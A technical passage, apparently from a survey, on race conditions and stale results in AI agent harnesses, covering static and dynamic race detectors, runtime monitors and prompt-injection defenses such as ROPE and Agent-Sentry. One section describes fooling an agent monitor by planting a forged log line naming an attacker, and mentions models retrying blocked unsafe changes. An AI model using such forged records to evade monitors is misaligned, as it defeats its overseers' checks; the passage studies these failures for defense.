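In one of the paper's examples, a method on the main thread holds a lock and writes to a counter. A second method reads the counter on the main thread without the lock, and a third reads it on another thread with the lock. This is safe because the write shares a thread with one read and a lock with the other. If a developer adds a method that writes to the counter from another thread while holding the lock, RacerD reports a race between that write and the unlocked read, because they share neither a thread nor a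 lock.

In just over a year, Facebook's developers fixed more than 2,500 issues flagged by RacerD, a static race detector. They reported only three races from production that it had missed, though people can easily fail to recognize a race. RacerD's designers chose to miss some races in order to avoid false alarms. Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018) report in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* that when the designers tried to catch more races, the extra false alarms made the results unusable. They proved that a stricter version never raises a false alarm under certain assumptions, but it made roughly 10% to 57% fewer reports.

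Static race detection still works well on conventional code. *RacerF* (Dacík and Vojnar, 2025) describes a detector for C programs that came second in its category in a 2025 competition, with only four false positives.

However, most of the real concurrency bugs in the earlier studies were atomicity violations, which RacerD doesn't look for. In an example from Infer's manual, *RacerD*, a program checks whether a list is empty and, if so, adds an item. The program holds the lock during each operation but releases it in between, so another thread can add an item after the check.

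RacerD would be even less useful for a harness built on an event loop. All the callbacks run on one thread, which RacerD counts as protection, so it would not report the bug in the Node.js program that lost an item when two requests overlapped. It also doesn't support Python or JavaScript, the languages LangGraph's two versions are written for.

### Why the calls hide the workflow

A LangGraph developer builds a workflow with calls like these:

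```python
g.add_node("edit", edit_code)
g.add_node("test", run_tests)
g.add_edge("edit", "test")
```

A general-purpose analyzer treats these as three ordinary function calls that take text as input. Python itself doesn't make `run_tests` wait for `edit_code`. LangGraph enforces that order later, using the graph the calls built. The analyzer would need a model of LangGraph's scheduling to determine which steps can overlap, and another model to determine what happens when two steps write to the same place.

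Chen and colleagues built APSIS, published in November 2026, to supply both. It supports six frameworks. After a framework builds its workflow, APSIS translates the result into a common graph without running any of the steps. The graph consists of steps, such as model calls and tools, edges that carry data or control between them, and channels, which are named slots of shared state. Each channel has a reducer, the rule for combining writes, such as keeping only the last value or adding every value to a list.

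APSIS then applies 12 detectors, each of which is a logical rule about the graph. Several of them depend on this definition:

$$\text{concurrent}(u,v) \Leftarrow u \neq v \,\land\, \neg\text{reaches}(u,v) \,\land\, \neg\text{reaches}(v,u)$$

Two different steps are concurrent if no path leads from either one to the other. This resembles Lamport's definition of concurrent events, but it applies to steps in a plan instead of events in a run.

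### Three detectors on a small workflow

Suppose a workflow starts three steps at once: `edit`, `unit_tests` and `browser_tests`. Each has an edge to `deploy`. Both test steps write their outcome to a channel called `verdict`, which keeps only the last value, and both run their commands in the same shell. They read the project files, which `edit` is changing. Three of the APSIS detectors would flag this workflow:

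| Detector | What it looks for | What it finds here | A possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing write | Two concurrent steps that write to a channel that keeps only the last value | Both test steps write to `verdict` | A reducer that keeps both outcomes |
| Aliased instance | Two steps that use the same changeable object | Both test steps use one shell | A separate shell for each |
| Stale read | A step that writes to a store and another that reads it, with no path from the write to the read | The tests may read the files before `edit` has finished | An edge from `edit` to each test step |

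All three faults can mislead the agent. A pass from the browser tests could replace a failure from the unit tests, output in the shared shell could be attributed to the wrong call, and both results could describe old code.

The rules are approximate. If a router sends each request to one of two steps that both write to `reply`, no path connects the steps, so they count as concurrent under the definition even though only one runs. The aliased-instance rule doesn't require the steps to be concurrent, so it would also flag two steps designed to use one shell in turn.

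Loops cause a more serious problem because they can remove warnings that are still needed. Suppose the developer adds the edges from `edit` to the tests, and then an edge from each test step back to `edit` so that the agent can fix failures. Every step in the loop can now reach every other. The racing-write warning disappears because the two test steps are no longer concurrent by the published definition, although they still run side by side. The stale-read warning disappears too, because a path now leads from `edit` to the tests. But if the tests run in the background, an old run can still finish after the next edit, as in run A.

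### How accurate is APSIS?

Chen and colleagues collected 861 issue reports from 13 frameworks and classified 783 of them as workflow bugs. They built a test suite of 135 bugs, each with a broken workflow and its repaired version. APSIS flagged 84% of the broken workflows (recall), and 91% of its warnings were about broken workflows (precision). For corrupted shared state, the category that includes the three detectors above, recall was 81% and precision was 93%. Without the rules that use details such as reducers, recall in this category fell to 31%.

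They ran several other tools on the same suite. CodeQL is GitHub's general-purpose code analyzer, and the extended version reads the workflow graph directly.

| Tool | Broken workflows flagged | Repaired workflows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 80% | 54% |
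| DeepSeek-V4 as judge | 88% | 67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The extended CodeQL did little better because the shape of a graph doesn't show how a channel combines writes. The language models found about as many of the broken workflows as APSIS did, but they also flagged about half or more of the repaired ones. When Chen and colleagues counted a detection only if the model named the right category of bug, recall fell to 39–44%. The GPT-4o monitor in *Mind the Gap*, which judged pairs of tools by their descriptions, also did poorly. Newer models may do better, but a developer would still need to measure how often they flag repaired code.

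The figures for APSIS probably overstate how well it would work in practice. The suite includes only bugs that are visible in the workflow graph, so its 84% recall doesn't apply to agent bugs in general. The suite also has bugs in half its workflows, which is unlikely in practice. If one workflow in 20 had a bug and the true and false positive rates stayed the same, only about 36% of APSIS's warnings would be correct.

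The best evidence that APSIS is useful comes from real projects, where it found 36 previously unknown bugs. Maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. Chen and colleagues don't say how many false alarms they had to discard along the way. Several of the bugs could lead to the kinds of failure classified earlier, and maintainers have fixed all five of these:

| Project | Bug | Kind of failure |
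|---|---|---|
| OctoBot | Runs share one slot for a thread ID, so an approval can resume the wrong run | Wrong destination |
| DeerFlow | A new code path drops the thread ID | Wrong destination |
| LlamaIndex | The code invents a call ID when one is missing | Wrong destination |
| PipesHub | A retried task leaves its old result where later steps can read it | Out of date |
| SurfSense | A step that should wait for two branches runs twice | Out of order |

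### Does LangGraph lose conflicting writes or reject them?

In the earlier LangGraph example from Chen and colleagues, one worker's result silently overwrites another's. Later in the paper, they say that LangGraph either loses a write this way or stops with an error. According to a forum reply to MSJavaScript in *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, LangGraph raises an error if the writes occur in the same superstep. A superstep is a round in which LangGraph runs every ready step, waits for them all to finish and then combines their writes.

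The forum reply is right. LangChain's official documentation page *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* describes the same error for two steps that write to one ordinary field in the same round. Even the issue report that Chen and colleagues cite for the silent loss has the error's name in its title. But when the steps write in different rounds, the later write replaces the earlier one without an error.

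So the outcome depends on the lengths of the branches. In the original release workflow, both test steps run in the first round, and LangGraph stops with an error. Now suppose the developer adds a step before `browser_tests` to install a browser:

1. In the first round, `unit_tests` fails and writes "failed" to `verdict`.
2. In the second round, `deploy` reads "failed" and does nothing. Meanwhile, `browser_tests` passes and writes "passed".
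3. In the third round, `deploy` runs again, reads "passed" and releases the code.

This sequence raises no errors. `deploy` runs twice because each edge into it can start it separately. The forum reply demonstrates this with a similar graph in LangGraph 1.2.9. The developer can use a single edge that waits for all the branches, but then `deploy` never runs if a router skips one of them. Alternatively, marking `deploy` with `defer=True` makes it wait until nothing else is pending. Either method prevents the double run, but `verdict` still needs a reducer that keeps the failure.

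A racing-write warning is useful even when LangGraph would raise an error at runtime. APSIS found a racing write in an example from NVIDIA's agent toolkit. It appeared only when a batch was large enough for several workers to write at once, so a developer who tested with a small batch would have seen no problem.

LangGraph's protection also applies only within a run. The reply to MSJavaScript warns that if two runs use the same thread ID at the same time, the behavior is undefined and they can overwrite each other's state. The LangGraph leak in which one caller's streamed text reached another caller also involved separate runs.

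### How common are these faults?

Three studies of fixed bugs and closed issues give a rough idea of what static analysis can find. In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026) classified 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents by both symptom and cause.

| Fault | Classified by | Share of the 409 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected internal state | Symptom | 7.1% |
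| Steps in an unexpected order | Symptom | 4.9% |
| Incomplete or incorrect trace | Symptom | 2.9% |
| Concurrency fault | Cause | 1.5% |

The first three add up to about 15%. Concurrency faults caused only six bugs, five of them in AutoGen. In one, the program didn't wait for its writes to finish, so they took effect in the wrong order. But other timing faults can fall under different categories. In SmolAgents, for example, a manager agent gave its final answer before collecting all the results from its parallel helpers, and the study counts this as unexpected output.

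Another six of the 409 bugs came from mishandled conversation history, including messages with the wrong role. In one, SmolAgents recorded a plan as an assistant message with nothing after it to show that planning was over, and some models kept planning instead of starting work. The fix added a user message telling the model to carry out the plan. The framework writes this message in the user's name, which makes authorship harder to track.

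Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*. They attributed 6.5% to faulty handling of state and context, including 1.0% to compaction that removed important information and 0.5% to lost conversation history. Another 3.5% came from incorrect tracking of file changes. The study has no category for race conditions, so those bugs must be spread among the other categories, perhaps under sessions that reset or processes that hang.

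*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) found that orchestration and execution problems were the most common type among 944 issues, but that category is broad. The paper's main example is an agent that passes structured data to a tool expecting plain text.

These percentages probably understate how common the faults covered here are. A crash produces an error message that a user can report, while an agent that deploys code based on an old test result may appear to have done its job. The study of 409 bugs leaves out such silent failures. The bugs in the coding tools were also all closed by December 12, 2025, before OpenAI introduced asynchronous tool calls with GPT-6.

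### What the workflow graph leaves out

In many coding agents, the model chooses whether to edit, test or deploy next, so the only graph available before the run is a loop between the model and its tools. Every step in that loop can reach every other, so APSIS has no order to check. It is better suited to pipelines whose order a developer has set in advance.

APSIS also tracks where data goes but not who wrote it. It records a "role" for each step, but this means the step's job, such as coordinating other agents. None of its 12 detectors checks the role of a message in the transcript. If a workflow connected its steps correctly but added a test log to the transcript as a user message, APSIS would raise no warning.

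A similar analyzer could look for missing origin labels. The following rule is only an illustration and isn't part of APSIS:

$$\text{unlabelled}(m) \Leftarrow \text{background}(v) \,\land\, \text{adds}(v,m) \,\land\, \exists k \in K:\ \neg\text{has}(m,k)$$

Here $v$ is a background job, $m$ is the message that the harness adds to the transcript when the job finishes, and $K$ is the list of required fields: the call ID, session ID, author and state version. The rule flags any message missing one or more of these fields, so it would catch a notice that contains only "all tests passed". A second rule could flag any message that contains tool output but names the user as its author.

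The harness's developers could get much the same result from an ordinary type checker, a tool that rejects code when a value has the wrong form. They would define a message type for late results with the same four required fields, and make the function that adds late results to the transcript accept only that type. Code that passed it a plain string would fail the check before anyone ran it. The developers would also have to stop background jobs from using the function that adds messages the user types.

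Both methods check that a label exists but not whether it is correct. The invented call ID in the LlamaIndex bug would satisfy any rule that requires a call ID. A message that wrongly labels run A's result as version 2 would also pass, because it has all four fields.

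## What can testing and runtime monitoring find?

Running a harness can show whether its labels are correct, which a type checker can't. But each run shows only one order of events, and a timing fault may appear only in a different order. Dynamic race detectors examine one run for signs that another could go wrong. Schedule fuzzers and interleaving tests change the order and run the program again. Monitors check whether events so far have followed given rules, either while the agent works or later from a log.

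### Locksets and happens-before

Savage, Burrows and colleagues (1997), in *Eraser*, describe a detector that checks whether threads use locks consistently. For each shared variable $v$, Eraser keeps a lockset $C(v)$, which at first contains every lock in the program. Each time a thread $t$ uses the variable, Eraser removes the locks that $t$ isn't holding:

$$C(v) \leftarrow C(v) \cap \text{held}(t)$$

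If the set becomes empty, no single lock protects the variable, and Eraser warns of a race. Suppose one thread updates a counter while holding lock 1, and another updates it an hour later while holding lock 2. The first update reduces the set to lock 1 and the second empties it, so Eraser reports the race despite the hour between the updates.

Eraser found real faults in three of four server programs and in 10% of about 100 student assignments, but it slowed programs down by a factor of 10 to 30 and raised many false alarms. Some of these were in code that passes work from one thread to another. In one server, the main thread received each request and gave it to a worker. The two threads never used the request's data at the same time, but Eraser reported a race because neither held a lock. A harness passes results in much the same way, so Eraser's lockset method suits it badly.

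The main alternative is to use vector clocks to find happens-before races, but full clocks are slow to compare. In *FastTrack*, Flanagan and Freund found that a detector can usually store just the thread that made the last write and that thread's count at the time. They call this pair an epoch, which is unrelated to the state epochs in ReplayBench. If thread 0 writes to a variable at count 4, the epoch is 4@0. A later write by thread 1 is ordered after that write, and so is safe, if thread 1's clock has at least a 4 in thread 0's position. FastTrack switches to a full clock when several threads read the variable in no fixed order.

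Flanagan and Freund compared detectors on 16 Java programs:

| Detector | Average slowdown | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 8.6 times | 27 |
| Full vector clocks | 89.8 times | 8 |
| FastTrack | 8.5 times | 8 |

All eight of FastTrack's warnings were real races, though some were harmless. Eraser missed two of the eight races despite giving more than three times as many warnings. On the programming tool Eclipse, FastTrack gave 30 warnings and Eraser gave 960.

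FastTrack can miss a race because of timing. Suppose two threads change `y` without holding a lock, but also use the same lock for something else. If thread 1 changes `y` and releases the lock before thread 2 takes it and changes `y`, the lock orders the two changes in that run. FastTrack then reports nothing, although the changes could collide in another run. Eraser would warn in either case.

A detector could instead search all the other orders that a recorded run allows, but Zhang notes that this problem is NP-complete, so practical tools look for narrower kinds of race. *Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples* (Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that even happens-before detection is usually too slow to leave on in a live product. The paper's detector examines a few short pieces of a run, and the number of events it examines doesn't grow with the run's length. It never raises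 a false alarm, but it can miss a race if the run contains few races.

### Detectors and fuzzers for event loops

An ordinary race detector treats everything on one thread as happening in a fixed order, so it would miss nearly every race on an event loop. Detectors for event-driven programs therefore treat two callbacks as ordered only if something guarantees that order, such as one callback scheduling the other.

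EventRacer does this for web pages and Android apps. In an example from Bielik's *Finding Bugs in Event-Driven Applications*, a page loads two images. The first image's load callback sets a variable to "Hi!", and the second's displays that variable. If the second image loads first, the page displays an undefined value. A harness has the same fault if one job's callback assumes that another's has already stored a result.

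A page can run so many short callbacks that a vector clock with a counter for each would be enormous. EventRacer groups callbacks into chains that share a counter. In a comparison by its developers, an earlier method used about 25 gigabytes of memory and timed out, while EventRacer needed 171 megabytes and 2.4 seconds. EventRacer still reports many harmless races, and it can find races only in code that runs. When the developers of a rival static detector tested EventRacer on Android apps, it missed 25.5 of 29.5 true races on average.

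Newer tools are more practical. *NodeRT* (2023) describes a detector for Node.js that found nine previously unknown harmful races. An older tool, NRace, found three of the nine and took 64 times as long on average.

Davis and colleagues built a fuzzer, Node.fz, that replaces the normal Node.js program and randomly changes the order in which callbacks run, so that rare orders turn up more often. One bug they studied was in Kue, which manages job queues. When a job failed but could be retried, Kue sent its database two updates, first "failed" and then "delayed", without waiting for the first to finish, so a job could end up in both states. A developer whose database always answers in order would never see this bug.

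Node.fz exposed known bugs more often than ordinary Node.js did and found new ones in two popular packages, with little loss of speed. It can also expose conflicts over files and databases. However, it relies on a crash or a failed test to reveal a fault, and a harness that assigns a result to the wrong call may produce neither.

### What a harness should log

To apply happens-before to a harness, a developer needs a log of its events and of the edges between them, meaning which event led to which. Six kinds of event cover most of a tool call's life:

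| Event | What to record | Edge from |
|---|---|---|
| Call issued | Call ID and session ID | The model turn that requested the call |
| Job started | Job ID, call ID and state version | The call |
| Completion | Job ID and outcome | The start of the job |
| Delivery | Job ID and the message's role | The completion |
| Model turn | The exact messages sent | The previous turn in the session, and every delivery in those messages |
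| Action | Its target and the target's state version | The model turn that requested the action |

The log also needs an edge from each file write to any later read that reflects the change. It should not order two completions just because the event loop handled one first.

In the example of the two test runs, a happens-before detector would report the race between the edit and run A's read of the code. This warning is useful, but the detector would give the same warning if the agent then deployed version 1 or deployed nothing.

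The deployment is wrong because A's pass describes version 1 and the agent deployed version 2. The agent made the edit and received the pass before it deployed, so there is a path from both events to the deployment, and the error isn't a race. To catch it, a monitor has to compare version numbers as well as the order of events.

The overhead of vector clocks is unlikely to matter in an agent harness. FastTrack has to process every use of shared memory, which can mean billions of operations. A harness might log a few hundred events in an hour, and a single model turn often takes seconds.

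### Trying every order with a scripted model

A harness also has few enough events that a test can sometimes try every order. Suppose $n$ background jobs are running, their completions can arrive at any time, and the model takes $k$ turns in a fixed sequence. The number of possible orders, or interleavings, is

$$\frac{(n+k)!}{k!}$$

There are $(n+k)!$ ways to order $n$ completions and $k$ turns, and $(n+k)!/k!$ of them keep the turns in sequence. Three completions and two turns give $5!/2! = 60$ such orders, and a test can run all of them. Six completions and five turns give 332,640.

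Fewer orders are possible when the turns themselves start the jobs, since a job can't finish before it begins. Suppose the model starts test run A in its first turn, edits the code and starts run B in its second, and decides whether to deploy in its third. The formula gives 20 orders for two completions and three turns, but only eight are possible. In three of those eight, A's pass is the only result or the latest one when the model decides. A developer with a fast test suite might never see any of these three dangerous orders.

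The test needs control over both the tools and the model. A scripted model is a small program that takes the real model's place and returns prepared replies. The test then works like this:

1. The scripted model makes the same tool calls in every run.
2. Substitute tools hold back each result until the test releases it.
3. The test releases the results at chosen points between the model's turns, and lets the harness finish handling each one.
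4. At every turn, the test checks the messages that the harness sent. Each result that has arrived should appear exactly once, with the correct call ID, session, author and state version.
5. The test starts again with the next order.

If a test with a real model ends in a wrong deployment, the harness may have mislabeled a result or the model may have ignored a correct label. The model may also behave differently the next time, which makes the fault hard to reproduce. A scripted model makes the same requests whatever it receives, so a wrong label in the messages must come from the harness or the test itself. Once the harness passes, the developer can send those correctly labeled messages to the real model many times, and any wrong actions are then the model's errors.

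The script should sometimes include a wrong request, such as deploying version 2 after A's pass, to test whether the harness would block it, as the gateway checks did in ReplayBench. However, a real model might react to an early failure by cancelling a job or starting three more, which would create orderings that a fixed script never produces.

When there are too many orders to try, a test can pick them at random, as Node.fz does. If all orders are equally likely and a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of them, the chance of missing it in $r$ runs is $(1-p)^r$. For the two test runs, $p$ is 3/8, and ten random runs would miss the fault less than 1% of the time. If a fault appears in only one of 60 orders, 180 random runs would miss it about 5% of the time, while a systematic test would find it within 60 runs.

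### A test suite with only one writer

A large test suite can miss every concurrency fault if nothing in it runs concurrently. bharatnpti reports this problem in a post on LangChain's forum, *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*. LangGraph has a conformance suite for checkpoint savers, the components that store an agent's state. In all 89 of the suite's clauses, a single saver writes one thing after another.

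bharatnpti ran the suite on LangGraph's in-memory saver, on its saver for the Postgres database, and on a saver built to accept writes from any number of workers on the same conversation. All three passed with the highest rating, "FULL". bharatnpti then showed what can happen with two workers and a real Postgres database:

1. Worker A starts a step of a conversation, and the test pauses it during a model call.
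2. Worker B takes over the same conversation, finishes it and returns an answer.
3. Worker A resumes and tries to save its result. The database already has B's result for that task, so it discards A's but reports success.
4. Worker A saves a new checkpoint, which branches off from the point where both workers started. LangGraph now treats this branch as the latest state.

B's final checkpoint is now unreachable, and the answer B returned no longer matches the saved conversation. Neither worker reports an error. This could easily happen to an agent if a supervisor program marks a slow worker as dead and starts another.

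The proposed remedy is an optional set of 15 clauses for savers described as controlling who may write. Such a saver would have to visibly refuse a write from a worker that another has replaced. A saver that ignores the replacement fails eight of the clauses. LangGraph has no standard error for a rejected write, which makes refusal harder. When bharatnpti made the saver raise an error anyway, the error was lost without a record in 28 of 56 configurations.

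Someone replying in the thread agreed that this looks like a real gap, and that a "FULL" rating doesn't imply safety with several writers. The demonstration used two processes on one machine and a deliberate pause, so it shows that the fault is possible but not how often it occurs. bharatnpti didn't test a real network failure.

### Checking what an agent could have known

A monitor can also check a rule when an agent acts. If several agents work together, the rule has to depend on what the acting agent could know by then, since a report may exist elsewhere but not have reached it. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a language for such rules and a monitor that evaluates them.

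In the main example, one agent runs tests, another checks security, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge a change. The part of the Committer's rule that concerns the tests is, in slightly shortened form:

$$@\text{Tests}.\textit{candidate} = \textit{candidate} \;\land\; @\text{Tests}\big((\neg\textit{failed} \land \neg\textit{pending})\ \mathsf{S}\ \textit{passed}\big)$$

The symbol $@\text{Tests}$ refers to the latest event at the test agent that the Committer could know about, and $\mathsf{S}$ means "since". The first half requires that the tests concern the version the Committer is about to merge. The second requires that they passed and haven't since failed or started again on another version.

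The monitor works in four steps:

1. Each agent keeps a vector clock and a table of the latest values it knows for every agent, limited to what the rules mention.
2. Every message between agents carries a copy of the sender's clock and table.
3. The receiver compares the clocks and copies only the entries that are newer than its own.
4. The receiver updates its own entry and works out which rules now hold. At a decision, the answer determines which branch the agent takes.

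The third step prevents an old report from replacing newer information just because it arrives last. Bollig proved that the monitor's answer always matches the formal definition of the rule, and checked the proof in Lean 4. The proof covers the algorithm but not the Python program that implements it.

In the two-run example, the first half of the rule would stop the bad deployment, because A's pass was for version 1. But Bollig's rule assumes the test agent works on one version at a time. Overlapping runs like A and B would need separate test agents or a separate record for each version.

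The rule also allows one kind of mistake by design. Suppose version 2 passes the required tests and a further check then finds a failure. The Committer will still merge version 2 if it decides before the failure report arrives. A monitor with a central log would detect the failure and block the merge, but the Committer has no access to such a log. To prevent this, a developer would have to make the Committer wait for every check to finish.

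The experiments so far are small. Evaluating the code-review rule took about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, not counting the time to encode and send each message, and added 1.2 kilobytes to the message. In a test with a different rule, increasing the number of agents from two to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

Bollig also asked the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to write six workflows with such rules. All six eventually worked, though in one Codex first checked the wrong agent's history, then found the error with its own tests. None of the six had to check that a result belonged to the right version, the check that matters most for stale results.

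### When planted text fools the monitor

Checking a rule about past events is only as reliable as the record of those events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used recorded agent runs from existing benchmarks rather than running agents themselves. They replayed the recordings through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules about time and data.

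Their general rules required an approval before any risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. These rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of its harmless runs. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action.

A more specific rule for banking tasks flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. This reduced false alarms on GPT-4o's harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. A similar rule for office tasks checked whether an email's recipient had appeared in the user's contacts or calendar.

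Kekatos and colleagues then attacked their own rules by planting in each log one line that named the attacker and was formatted like a genuine record. The banking rule stopped flagging 94% of the 403 transfers it had caught, and the office rule stopped flagging 99% of 203 emails. Naming the attacker in ordinary prose had no effect. The attack didn't need to fool a model, because the monitor treated any line in the right format as genuine.

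Their repair, call–answer binding, accepts a payee as known only if the name came back in answer to a lookup that the agent had made:

$$\text{known}(p) \iff \text{at some earlier point, } \text{lookup}(t) \text{ and then } \text{result}(t,p)$$

Here $t$ is the lookup and $p$ is the payee. The planted line did not answer any lookup, so it no longer counted, and the attack's success rate fell to zero for both rules. Detection and false alarms did not change. The two versions of the rule behave identically on logs without an attack, so a developer who tested only on ordinary runs would see no reason to prefer the safer one.

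The repair excludes this attack almost by definition, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. Kekatos and colleagues state that the repair won't stop an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or take control of the tool that answers. Text that an outsider wrote inside a genuine answer, such as the description of a bank transfer, could also be a problem, because binding identifies the call that produced the answer but not who wrote each line of it. The study only replayed old logs, so it doesn't show how an agent would react when a monitor blocked it.

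The published rule requires the answer to be the next event after the lookup, so it would need to change to handle late results. If a background lookup returned three turns later, the monitor would treat a legitimate payee as unknown and raise a false alarm. Matching by call ID would solve this, but a harness that delivers late output as a plain notification has already lost the call ID. Kekatos and colleagues propose 12 fields that every agent log should record, including the session, the source, the trust level and the state before and after each event. The list has no separate field for a call ID, and it would be sensible to add one.

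### Missing edges and harmless races

A monitor can't detect gaps in its own log, and a gap can cause either a false alarm or a missed conflict. If a harness waits for run A to finish before it edits the code but doesn't log the wait, the edit and the test run will look concurrent, and the monitor will raise a false alarm. If a person changes a file in an editor and nothing logs the change, the monitor will report no conflict and may accept a stale result. Bollig's proof doesn't address these gaps, because it covers only information carried in the monitored messages.

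Even with a complete log, a detector can't distinguish harmful races from harmless ones. The servers that Savage and colleagues tested had deliberate races in their usage statistics, where an approximate count was good enough. Similarly, the edit during run A is a race even if it only corrects a comment.

One way to tell whether a race is harmful is to run the program's operations in a different order and see what changes. *Practical AJAX Race Detection for JavaScript Web Applications* describes AjaxRacer, which combines race detection with controlled runs. It found harmful races in 12 of 20 widely used web pages, with very few false alarms.

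A developer could do something similar with an agent by replaying the same situation many times, with A's pass arriving last in half the runs and B's failure last in the other half. If the agent deployed in 18 of 20 runs with one order and two of 20 with the other, the order clearly affects its decision. But a model can respond differently to identical messages, so this test measures only the average effect. It can't establish whether the agent in the original run would still have deployed if the results had arrived in the other order.

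## Which design rules keep the origin attached to a result?

A harness can prevent most of the failures described so far by recording where each result comes from, keeping that record outside the transcript, and checking it both when the result arrives and before the agent acts on it. Databases have long worked this way. This is harder with agents because text from many sources ends up in one transcript, and a model may spend minutes reasoning between reading something and acting on it.

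### A completion record

The harness would store the record below for run A, the test run that passed on version 1. The record combines checks that researchers have mostly tested separately.

| Field | Run A |
|---|---|
| Session ID | The user's session |
| Call ID | Call A |
| Author | The test runner |
| Trust label | Data only |
| State version | Version 1 |
| Used-once flag | Unused |

The harness should fill in the first five fields when the job starts, because the code may change and the user may fork the session before the job finishes. The harness sets the flag when an action relies on the result.

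The harness should also look up these values itself instead of asking the model to repeat them. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, small open models proposed changes to a database, which accepted a change only if the item was still at an expected version. When the model supplied that version, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, compared with none when the harness supplied the version it had recorded at the time of the read. One model, Phi-4-mini, wrote down the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and a wrong number sometimes happened to match the item's new version. Larger models probably copy numbers more reliably, but they don't need to copy this one because the harness already has it.

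### Checking the two test runs

At delivery, the harness checks that the session is open, that the call ID belongs to a job in that session, and that it hasn't already delivered an outcome for that job. It then adds the result to the transcript as tool output and includes the version so that the model can see it.

Before a deployment, the harness looks for a result that justifies it. If $s$ is the session and $v$ is the version about to go out, the rule is:

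$$\text{allow}(v) \iff \exists r:\ \text{session}(r)=s \,\land\, \text{author}(r)=\text{test runner} \,\land\, \text{passed}(r) \,\land\, \text{version}(r)=v \,\land\, \neg\text{used}(r)$$

Here $r$ is a completion record. The example then runs like this:

1. The harness starts run A and records version 1. The agent edits the code and starts run B, for which the harness records version 2.
2. A passes. The delivery check succeeds, and the harness reports that the tests passed on version 1 and that the code is now at version 2.
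3. The model asks to deploy version 2 anyway. The harness finds no pass for version 2 and refuses.
4. B fails, so the harness still has no pass for version 2 and refuses any further request to deploy it.
5. The user agrees to deploy version 1 instead. A's record satisfies the rule, and the harness marks it as used.

A developer would still have to decide what happens when one version both passes and fails, as it can with unreliable tests.

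The wording of the refusal in step 3 affects whether the model retries the blocked change. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* tested different explanations after blocking an unsafe change. Models retried it 48.2% of the time when the notice contained only a statement that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, compared with 1.6% when it gave the failed condition and the current value.

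Each field stops one kind of failure and leaves a similar one untouched:

| Field | Stops | Doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Session ID | Another session's "tests_1 passed" arriving here | A server answering Bob's request with Alice's result |
| Call ID | The agent matching B's failure to run A | A's pass arriving on the right call but describing old code |
| Author | B's log looking like a message from the user | A line inside the log falsely quoting the user |
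| Trust label | A comment in the log waiving the failed test | The agent believing a false statement in the log |
| State version | A's pass justifying the deployment of version 2 | A change to a test database, if the counter covers only code |
| Used-once flag | One pass leading to two deployments | The model retrying a payment as a new call |

The harness has to store the flag outside the agent's checkpoints, or restoring a checkpoint would make a used result look unused. The retried payment needs an idempotency key that stays the same across attempts. Similar checks eliminated lasting errors in ReplayBench, though it did not test a case like run A's.

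### Rules for trust labels

A trust label belongs in a field that the text can't alter. In earlier experiments, a planted line formatted as a log record fooled a monitor, and a fake role label on a web page fooled summarizers. Asking the model for the label has a similar weakness, because the model has read the untrusted text. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) has an agent report the source of every tool input, but treats those reports as only partly reliable and combines them with other checks. The system blocked 94.3% of successful prompt injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

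When the harness or the model combines several texts, the new text should inherit the label of its least trusted source. A summary of a user's request and a web page would count as web content. Compaction under this rule would strip the user's own instructions of their authority, unless the harness carries the user's messages over word for word, with their labels, and summarizes only the rest. The messages would then still be available for the check that compares a summary with what the user really wrote.

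A notification should never count as approval, whatever text it contains. An approval needs its own record, which includes the action and the version approved. The harness should create this record only when a person types or clicks something. Author and role should also be separate fields, because a user's answer can arrive as tool output in OpenAI's asynchronous format.

### ROPE: labels fixed on arrival

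Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, apply the first of these rules strictly. ROPE is a defense against prompt injection that controls where the inputs to sensitive tools, such as a payee or an email address, may come from:

1. A model reads the user's request, but no tool output, and chooses a rule for each sensitive input. If the user writes "follow the instructions in Alice's email", the rule may accept values from Alice.
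2. When tool output arrives, a labeler outside the agent sorts each entry by origin. It trusts the user's request, entries from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and protected fields in the user's own records. It treats everything else as untrusted.
3. Before a tool changes anything, ordinary code checks that each sensitive value appears in a source that its rule accepts.

The labeler doesn't use an entry's content and never changes a label later, so rewording an attack can't improve its label. On the AgentDyn benchmark, attacks on four agent models using ROPE succeeded 0.2–0.3% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 46.7% to 36.7%. Among competing defenses with low attack success rates, the best completed 18.3% of ordinary tasks.

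Most of ROPE's wrong refusals came from requests that relied on an untrusted document for an important value. One user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill using the payment details in the bill. The account number appeared nowhere else, so ROPE refused the payment, just as it would have refused a forged number. Of 411 runs without an attack, 96 failed after ROPE refused something, and 83 of those were cases like this.

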